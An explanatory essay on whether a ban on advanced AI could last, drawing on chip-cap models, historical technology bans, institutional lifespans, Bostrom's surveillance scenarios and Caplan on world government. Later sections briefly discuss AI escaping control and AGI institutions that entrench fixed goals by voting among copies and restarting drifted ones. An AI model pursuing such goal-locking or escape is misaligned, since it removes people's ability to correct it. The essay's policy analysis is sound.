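The window shrinks in this model because computing power grows during the pause. If a treaty froze each side's stock of chips, the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up, however late it started. Enough monitoring would reduce each country's gain of 1.5 by about 0.86, and cooperation could continue indefinitely. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China impose such a cap by limiting yearly production to what is needed to replace old chips and modestly expand permitted uses.

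Even an imperfect cap would help a great deal. Gan also considers two countries of equal strength, either of which would gain a decisive advantage from 12 months of secret work if it began on the first day. If research speeds up at a rate of γ per month, cooperation lasts until month

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(6.9γ) − 1)].

With computing power doubling every six months, the formula gives 12.4 months. If a cap held that growth to 10% a year, the formula would give about 12 years.

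But better algorithms can substitute for extra chips. Suppose the stock of chips is frozen and a threefold improvement in algorithms helps a researcher as much as three times the compute. If algorithms improve threefold each year, cooperation between equals lasts about 15 months. If a research ban slows the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, it lasts nearly four and a half years. A cap on chips therefore achieves little without a research ban, and the same is true of a research ban if data centres keep growing at their present speed.

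A cap would also limit the overhang, the computing power and methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. If computing power doubled every six months for three years, developers would restart with 64 times as much as they had when they stopped. The critic of indefinite pauses argues that governments fearing such a jump could keep extending a pause they had meant to be short. But a cap would leave hospitals, laboratories and businesses with fewer chips for the AI that remained legal.

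### An end to monitoring

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They think that nobody can stop AI research completely. With enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways of building AI, or a rogue group would get around the ban. Humanity could in theory stay at its present level forever, but they guess that this would take draconian control over people's thoughts and activities, and they would not want humanity to stay there even without such control.

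They hope instead to hold superintelligence back for several decades, while biotechnology produces much more intelligent people who could build it safely. That would be difficult, because even if algorithms improved by only 17% a year, within 30 years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that needs 100 times as much compute today. If algorithms improved faster, regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

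Safety research may shorten the time a ban could hold. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who study how existing language models work would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to make it safe. Yet matched safety research prolongs cooperation in Gan's model, and the MIRI draft depends on such research to make it safe to lift the restrictions. Governments could restrict this research too, but then the ban would delay superintelligence without making it any safer to build.

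## Have societies kept useful technologies unused for long?

Cheaper chips and better algorithms would make a ban on AI harder to enforce, but a lasting ban also requires people to keep refusing a useful technology that they could build. The best-known argument that they will eventually build it is the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

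He argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones its results. People may reach the same capability by another route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even while they went on inventing other things. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be an attempt to bring about the second case. If all research stopped, the conjecture would not apply, because it assumes that research continues.

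No historical case can refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline. People might shun a technology for 300 years and then build it. Many apparent counterexamples also fail because the conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices. The United States gave up Project Westford, which put copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites now relay signals instead.

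Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes the conjecture to mean that an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability if someone needed or wanted it. On that reading, the conjecture would hold even if people knew how to build superintelligence and never did. A ban could therefore succeed even if the conjecture is true, but it would have to restrain people who were able to build the banned technology.

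That gets harder as the number of such people grows, because, as Sandberg points out, any large group contains outliers. Suppose that each organisation able to build a forbidden AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The ban's chance of failing each year is then 0.1% with ten such organisations and nearly 10% with a thousand. With a thousand, it will probably be broken within about seven years.

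### Five attempts at restraint

History can at least show how long restraint has lasted, and under what conditions.

| What people restrained | Start | Duration | Incentive to defect | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Early 1600s | About 250 years | Weak: Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign armies | Licences for gunsmiths, inspections of villages | People kept their guns but hardly improved them |
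| Biological weapons | Convention signed in 1972, in force from 1975 | 51 years in force | Fear that rivals were cheating, though the weapons' military value was doubtful | None in the treaty | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Treaty of 1963 | 63 years; nearly 46 since the last known test by anyone | Moderate: underground tests could replace most of them | Fallout samples, satellites | Members complied; France and China, which had not signed, stopped later |
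| Human reproductive cloning | National bans from the late 1990s | Nearly 30 years | Weak: few people want it | National laws and medical regulators | No confirmed birth |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Scientists' statement of 2015 | Three years until the first known breach | Moderate, and rising as the methods improve | Ethics committees and national laws | Three children born; the scientist went to prison |

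The Japanese case is the only one that lasted for centuries, and also the most misleading. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and warlords were soon using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns then brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, while the samurai returned to the sword. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes a stronger claim in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), listing a 250-year ban on firearms.

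Later historians found no such ban. David Howell, for example, showed that villagers owned large numbers of guns, which they used to protect their crops from animals. The shoguns regulated these guns, and regional lords kept their own gunners. Japanese gunsmiths did fall far behind Europe's, but after the 1630s their customers had no major wars to fight. The arrival of American warships in 1853 gave Japan's rulers a reason to want modern weapons, and the rulers began acquiring them within a few years. Japan shows that a weapon can go without improvement for two centuries when one government controls its manufacture and nobody urgently needs a better one, but it is not an example of people resisting a strong temptation.

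The Soviet Union had a stronger incentive to cheat and much less to fear from inspectors. It helped to sponsor the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and soon afterwards set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to develop such weapons. The secret programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

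Sandberg thinks the taboo on biological weapons still limits their spread, and no country openly has such a programme today. The convention may well have made the world safer despite the Soviet breach, but a ban on superintelligence that failed on this scale would have failed completely.

Governments found it much easier to keep the promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because everyone could detect a large explosion and the 1963 treaty still let them test underground. Under an earlier, informal moratorium, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built. Because testing could continue underground, the treaty mainly reduced fallout and did little to slow the arms race. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.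 This is good evidence that rivals can keep a promise for decades when violations are easy to detect, but these governments kept their weapons and gave up only one place to test them.

Most countries with advanced biology condemned or banned human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Hardly anyone wanted to clone humans, and Sandberg attributes the success of the bans simply to this low demand. The obstacle is probably no longer purely technical, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

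Editing the genes of embryos has a clearer use, because it might prevent inherited disease. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

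Sandberg cites He Jiankui as an example of the completion conjecture. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses the same case as evidence of restraint, because countries barely pursue human genetic modification even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Both are right, since one determined scientist was enough to break the norm, but his punishment helped keep others from following him. It is uncertain how long this restraint will last, because in 2025 an American company raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be done safely.

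Society can tolerate an occasional breach of this kind. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much of them people built. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban that worked as well as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

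### When do bans work?

Sandberg looks at a wider range of cases. None of the bans he considers was completely effective, but he finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

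Advanced AI has only one of the favourable features, which is that training the best models still takes enormous data centres. Demand is very strong, and several companies and at least two governments would have to agree to stop. A trained model is also a file that people can copy. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code crossed borders too easily, and any dangerous model that leaked would be just as hard to contain.

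Sandberg argues that bans reduce research and commerce more than use, because researchers mostly work in the open, obey the law and depend on other people for money and prestige. Drug laws, for instance, drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs while people went on taking them. American secrecy orders on patents seem to have reduced later work on the same inventions, even after officials lifted them. A ban on developing AI would have this advantage over a ban on using it, and might slow research a great deal without stopping all of it.

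### Technologies that seemed too valuable to refuse

Several researchers have looked for cases where people gave up a technology despite a strong incentive to use it. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, many of which need further investigation. They include "death dust" radiological weapons, military weather control and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to design. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

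Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember weapons that were built better than weapons that were not. They may also assume that an abandoned weapon could never have worked, and so overlook a decision not to build it.

That warning is fair, but a list of possible cases can also exaggerate how much restraint societies have shown. Some of the delays in the Verfassungsblog essay had nothing to do with caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons still relied on a nuclear-armed ally's weapons for protection.

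AI itself is one case. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Other funders later took up the goal, much as the completion conjecture would predict.

Grace offers a shorter list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethical concerns. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939. This supports her claim that useful inventions can go undeveloped, though not for very long once someone tries to develop them.

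AI Impacts has examined three cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Nuclear power is one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the other two:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed the experiments needed to develop it.
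- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved 100,000 to a million lives and $1–10 trillion during the Covid pandemic. Ethics boards rarely allow them, partly because a board gets the blame if a trial goes wrong and little credit if it goes well.

These sums are large enough to compare with the gains people expect from AI, but AI Impacts doubts that anyone could have kept much of the money. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across everyone, so whoever paid for it would receive only a small share. The group considers this the main reason to question whether its cases show much resistance to temptation. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they build.

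AI also lacks other features that have helped restraint in the past. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, people have found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work before any profitable use, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. Companies can sell each new generation of AI models, so they can earn money before they reach superintelligence.

Norms among scientists can be powerful early in a field, but they can break suddenly. For decades, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering. AI Impacts reports that after one influential scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. The group doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many people have built their careers on it.

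None of these lists can give a success rate, because their compilers looked for technologies that people had refused and did not count every failed attempt to refuse one. A fair test would start with every serious proposal to ban a technology and record the outcome of each. Margarine would then count as a failure, since Canada banned it in 1886 and lifted the ban in 1949.

### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

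Restraint might get easier with time if people lost the skills they needed to break it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen with nuclear weapons. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention, so in a qualified sense the bomb would have been uninvented.

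MacKenzie and Spinardi base this on history and on interviews with designers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists also took longer than the Americans had, even though some of them had worked on the original.

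By the 1990s American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the country.

The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by the war. A later American case better isolates the effect of losing skills. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing old warheads needed a material called Fogbank, but few production records survived and most of the people who had made it had left. When the engineers followed the old process, the product was not good enough. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that the original makers had not known this.

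The same kind of loss is affecting other parts of the American weapons industry. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* describes a forum where two of the industry's leaders said that many specialised skills had become scarce and that important production capabilities needed rebuilding. But the engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, and with enough money the industry can probably recover the rest, so uninvention delays a determined government without stopping it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

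How much of this applies to AI depends on which skill people would need. Training a leading model takes much tacit knowledge, such as how to choose the data, keep thousands of chips working together and recognise early that a run is going wrong. If the few hundred most important researchers changed careers without training successors, a later team would have to relearn much of this.

Using a finished model takes much less expertise than building one. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge, which covers anything that people can store and transfer in "computer files", and a trained model is a computer file. Someone who copied it would have its abilities without understanding how its makers produced them, whereas Fuchs's description of the bomb could not enrich uranium or shape explosives. Models that can write code and explain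 how to train other models would also preserve some of the expertise that human researchers forgot.

The permitted uses of AI would also preserve the skills needed to build advanced systems. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats disarmament as dismantling a whole weapons complex, which suggests that dismissing a few designers would not be enough. If a treaty let companies keep training small models, thousands of engineers would still practise most of the skills needed to train large ones. To uninvent advanced AI, governments would also have to shut down much of the permitted industry and wait perhaps 40 years for its engineers to retire. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would reduce the skill needed to start again.

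### How long do institutions last?

A ban also depends on the governments and agencies that enforce it. If an international agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37% (0.99^100).

Whether 1% is realistic depends on what the agreement most resembles. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that about half of constitutions written since 1789 had ended by the age of 19, and that only about a fifth lasted 50 years. Ancient empires lasted longer, averaging 220 years among the 41 examined in Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). The table converts these findings into yearly rates, assuming that the chance of ending stays the same at every age.

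| Institution | Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National constitution | 3.6% | 16% | 3% | Practically zero |
| Agreement in the example | 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Ancient empire | 0.45% | 80% | 63% | 10% |

A constant rate fits Arbesman's empires well, but it may not hold for states in general. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries before levelling off. If treaties aged in the same way, a treaty that had succeeded for fifty years would not be guaranteed to succeed for another fifty.

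The modern record is too short to show whether societies can keep useful technologies unused for long. If agreements like the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests had a 5% chance of failing each year, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing 46 years without a test. The 46 years without one therefore show only that the annual failure rate is probably below 5%. At 5%, an agreement would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century.

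Rules can outlive the institutions that made them, so the figures for constitutions and empires are too pessimistic when applied to a ban. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but Russia took over its treaty obligations and has not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. Suppose that an AI agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that after each collapse governments have an 80% chance of restoring it before anyone builds superintelligence. The yearly chance of disaster is then 0.2%, and the chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 82%.

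A treaty that depends on two great powers is more fragile. If the United States and China each had an independent 1% chance a year of leaving for good, and neither would continue alone, the treaty would have a 13% chance of lasting a century.

By these figures, a temporary pause is much more likely to last than a permanent ban. At a 1% yearly chance of collapse, a 20-year pause has an 82% chance of lasting its full term. To have even a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, an agreement would need a yearly chance of collapse below 0.07%, less than a sixth of the rate at which the empires in Arbesman's study ended.

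## Would a lasting ban require a surveillance state?

A ban that lasted for centuries would need stronger enforcement than any past treaty has had. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes in detail how strong that enforcement might have to be. He thinks only luck has so far kept humanity from inventing a technology that destroys civilisation.

If his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, continued invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, so civilisation might still recover. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

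- States have limited powers of preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited global governance. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have diverse motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

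Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different kinds of protection.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few individuals with unusual motives | Policing that stops them before they act |
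| 2a | A nuclear power that strikes first escapes retaliation | A few powerful states | Global governance that can bind those states |
| 2b | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times as much as they really do | Millions of people, each contributing a little | Global governance, usually without closer surveillance |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

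### When giving up a technology is not enough

Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a halt would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. If that were possible, it would cause permanent stagnation, which he regards as an existential catastrophe.

He supports narrower limits on research that offers little benefit and would make mass destruction easier. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would let weapons plants be smaller and use less energy. Similarly, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, objects that such rules mostly restrict the wrong people.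 A ban on laser enrichment would stop General Electric and Hitachi from using it for peaceful power, but might do little to stop North Korea.

Narrow limits also fail if the dangerous knowledge is easy to rediscover and the materials are everywhere. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear bombs can be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. The American government bans nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists work out why, and a few tell others. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. After several cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom treats this as the optimistic version because law and order survive.

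Changing people's motives would not help much either. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, it would have about 8,000 members. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5–10% of that range.

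States would therefore have to catch these people before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. But if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone in danger. A global institution would then have to impose preventive policing.

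Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it, and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it.

He argues that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not endorse the Panopticon, and he leaves open whether the reason outweighs the dangers, which include despots who cannot be overthrown and a world government that never allows anyone to try an alternative. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* repeatedly calls the Panopticon his plan, but a commenter on the essay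 rightly objected that he discusses these dangers himself.

The essay is more persuasive when it argues that surveillance is not the only general protection. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defend people against engineered diseases without anyone watching every laboratory, and faster progress might bring such protections sooner. A protection against a hostile superintelligence is harder to name, and the obvious candidate is a friendly superintelligence, which a ban would also forbid.

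For now, AI belongs mainly in type 2a. Bostrom gives the example of a race in which the leading developer must either launch a superintelligence before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Preventing that requires an agreement that binds a few governments and companies, and Bostrom doubts that closer surveillance of citizens would do much to restrain states. If a small group could train the same system on a few computers, the problem would be closer to type 1, and possibly worse, because people with no wish to destroy anything could build the system to make money.

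### The argument for a police state

The critic of indefinite pauses argues that a long ban on AI would eventually face exactly that problem. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who broke the ban would gain enormously. A country that developed advanced AI alone might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.
2. Computing gets cheaper and methods improve until small groups can train advanced AI.
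3. Better methods come mostly from small experiments and shared ideas, so stopping them means policing what people may study and say.
4. Enforcement would therefore have to reach every country and every small group, and be stronger than the temptation to cheat.
5. Only a world government with intrusive surveillance could do that.

The critic cites tax havens as evidence of how strong the temptation to break a ban would be. Most governments would like to close them, but some countries still profit from offering low taxes, and AI would be worth far more. The critic tentatively concludes that only a global police state could plausibly make a ban last more than a few decades. Creating one might require wars against countries that refused to join. Its effects could also outlast it, just as communist rule still influences how people vote in the former East Germany.

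In the near term, the argument's weakest step is the one about falling costs. If training the best models always took enormous data centres, inspectors would only have to find a few large, visible projects. One defender of long bans expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically once money and talent leave the field. That could make a ban last years or decades longer, but a permanent ban requires costs to stop falling while they are still more than any small group can afford.

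Even if costs fell a long way, governments might not have to watch everyone. As long as dangerous training needs specialised chips, inspectors can count the chips without monitoring every small group directly or putting cameras in anyone's home. This doesn't fully answer the point about ideas, since inspectors would still have to watch some researchers. Watching all 70,000 or so who attend the top AI conferences would be a serious intrusion, but it would affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

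Others deny that strict enforcement needs a world government. The defender of long bans suggests that someone told in 1978 that the American nuclear industry was about to stall for more than 40 years might have predicted a war or a police state. Instead, ordinary regulation made new reactors too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Governments have also kept the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere without forming a world government. But both examples involve technologies that need large facilities, and the defender concedes that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

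The defender doubts that a police state would preserve a ban for a thousand years any better than ordinary laws would. Any institution lasts only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and a regime will not survive once its own leaders stop believing in it. This is a good objection to relying on force, but it does not show that persuasion would work for a thousand years either.

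Another reply is that tyranny would not follow even if every step of the argument is right, because people forced to choose between a police state and AI would probably let the ban lapse. The critic answers that the argument still counts against a long ban, since the ban would be either infeasible or dangerous. The critic also thinks global totalitarianism is less far-fetched than it sounds, since about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies.

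Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the argument against a permanent ban, which is one reason they want theirs to end after several decades. The argument is much stronger against a 500-year ban than a 20-year one, because inspectors could probably rely on chips for most of the 20 years, while anyone rejecting the argument over 500 years would have to assume that dangerous training never becomes cheap.

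### A government with no outside world

If a ban did produce a world government, people might find it very hard to remove. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because their dictators died and the successors were unwilling to continue to accept the suffering their rule caused, not because their policies had failed. Communist rule was secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

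These successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind its neighbours. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because its leaders would know of no better society and no rival could overtake them. Caplan thinks stagnation could make such a government more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid dangerous change". A world government created to stop one kind of progress might therefore stay in power more easily if it stopped the rest too.

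Caplan does not expect better surveillance by itself to make such regimes last longer, since the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the greater danger to a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top. He worries more about brain scans that reveal people's doubts, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that keep dictators alive.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but the danger is that it might later decay, with no free countries left outside it. He warns that exaggerated fears of global disaster could become the reason for creating a world government, but accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed.

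He draws on very few cases, and one of them, North Korea, partly contradicts him. Three generations of the Kim family have ruled there since 1948, although a much richer and freer country lies just across the border. Isolation has helped the regime last, as he would expect, but its neighbours have not overwhelmed it.

### Comparing the risks

Caplan puts a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He lowers the probability to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if that number falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

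They allow a rough comparison with the risk from AI. On his figures, each extra percentage point in the chance of world government adds about a quarter of a point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Let r be the existential risk from AI that a ban would prevent, g the amount by which the ban would raise the chance of world government, and b how bad lasting totalitarianism is compared with extinction. If nothing else matters, the ban is worthwhile when

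r > 0.249 × g × b.

The table gives the largest acceptable value of g, in percentage points.

| Risk from AI that the ban prevents | Totalitarianism half as bad as extinction | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 points | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 points | Any increase | 80 | 40 |

Someone who thinks a ban would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points should accept a treaty between independent countries that makes world government 5 points more likely, since that adds only about 1.2 points of totalitarian risk. They should reject a ban that makes world government certain, unless lasting totalitarianism is at most about half as bad as extinction. If the risk from AI is only 1%, even a treaty that makes world government modestly more likely may do more harm than good. Yudkowsky and Soares should accept nearly any increase in the chance of world government.

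A thousand-year tyranny could still end, which is a reason to consider it less bad than extinction, though Caplan suggests that an eternal one might be worse. His estimates also cover countries merging for any reason, and a government formed to enforce a ban might be more dangerous than average because it would have to watch people and suppress forbidden research.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's Panopticon, points out that states have already come closer than anyone else to devastating civilisation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodians. Some of these deaths came from wars between states, which a world government might prevent, but others came from governments killing their own people.

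Advanced AI could itself help a tyrant stay in power, so a ban that prevented this would remove some totalitarian risk as well as adding some.

### What could make a ban permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine that danger in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such institutions. They also assume that researchers have found a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend.

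Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store them in AI systems able to judge new situations. It could also keep many copies of these systems and follow the majority when the copies disagreed. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that most of them were wrong would be about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. The institution could also restart an old copy if it suspected newer ones had drifted.

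The institution would then replace its officials, soldiers and police with AI systems that shared its goals. This would remove most of the things that have ended governments. AI officials would not die of old age or lose faith, and AI soldiers could not join a coup. If the institution already dominated the world, it could prevent anyone from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues mention a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction as one goal such an institution could enforce.

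An institution that forgoes advanced AI would have to depend on people. Its leaders would age and its officials could change their minds, so a tyranny that enforced an AI ban would still face the problem of succession. This makes both permanent tyranny and a permanent ban less likely. Longer lives would not necessarily solve the succession problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways.

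They allow that weaker AI, or a combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. They also think an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and then extend that to centuries. A supposedly temporary enforcement agency could become permanent this way, even if nobody had planned it.

Enforcing the ban might require the AI systems it forbids, depending on what has to be detected. If one guard could watch 100 people, Bostrom's Panopticon would need 82 million guards on duty at any moment, or about 340 million working 40-hour weeks, so AI would have to do most of the watching. Permitted systems could probably recognise someone assembling a bomb, but it is much harder to tell whether unfamiliar code is a better way to train AI. A system that could judge this as well as the best researchers could probably also help invent such methods, so it would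 come close to what the ban forbids.

A government enforcing the ban could keep advanced AI for itself, but people who feared that AI would escape control would have to fear the government's AI too. If researchers had made AI safe enough to trust with enforcement, the main reason left for the ban would be the danger of misuse. The government would also have technology that could keep it in power for millions of years.

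## Is a ban better than racing to make AI safe, and when would it end?

Enforcing a permanent ban might require the AI it forbids, so most people who want to stop AI development expect it to resume one day. They have to show that pausing is better than continuing and making AI safe along the way.

### The case for building

The most common argument for continuing to develop AI is still Vinge's, that whoever stops only hands the lead to somebody else. Anthropic's safety policy now reflects this argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

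Safety research may also need capable systems to study, which is why Bostrom favours pausing late. Until such a system exists, nobody knows which algorithms it will use, so researchers can only look for methods that might carry over from its predecessors.

Advanced AI could also offer lasting protection, whereas a ban protects people only until somebody breaks it. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. It could presumably also stop anyone from building a hostile rival.

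The argument about competitors is much weaker against a halt that binds everyone close to building advanced AI. The need for capable systems is a reason to halt later rather than never. The hope of protection depends on the AI being aligned, which is disputed.

### The case for stopping

Safety work takes time, and developers who are only months apart cannot spare much of it. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safety may also make each run longer.

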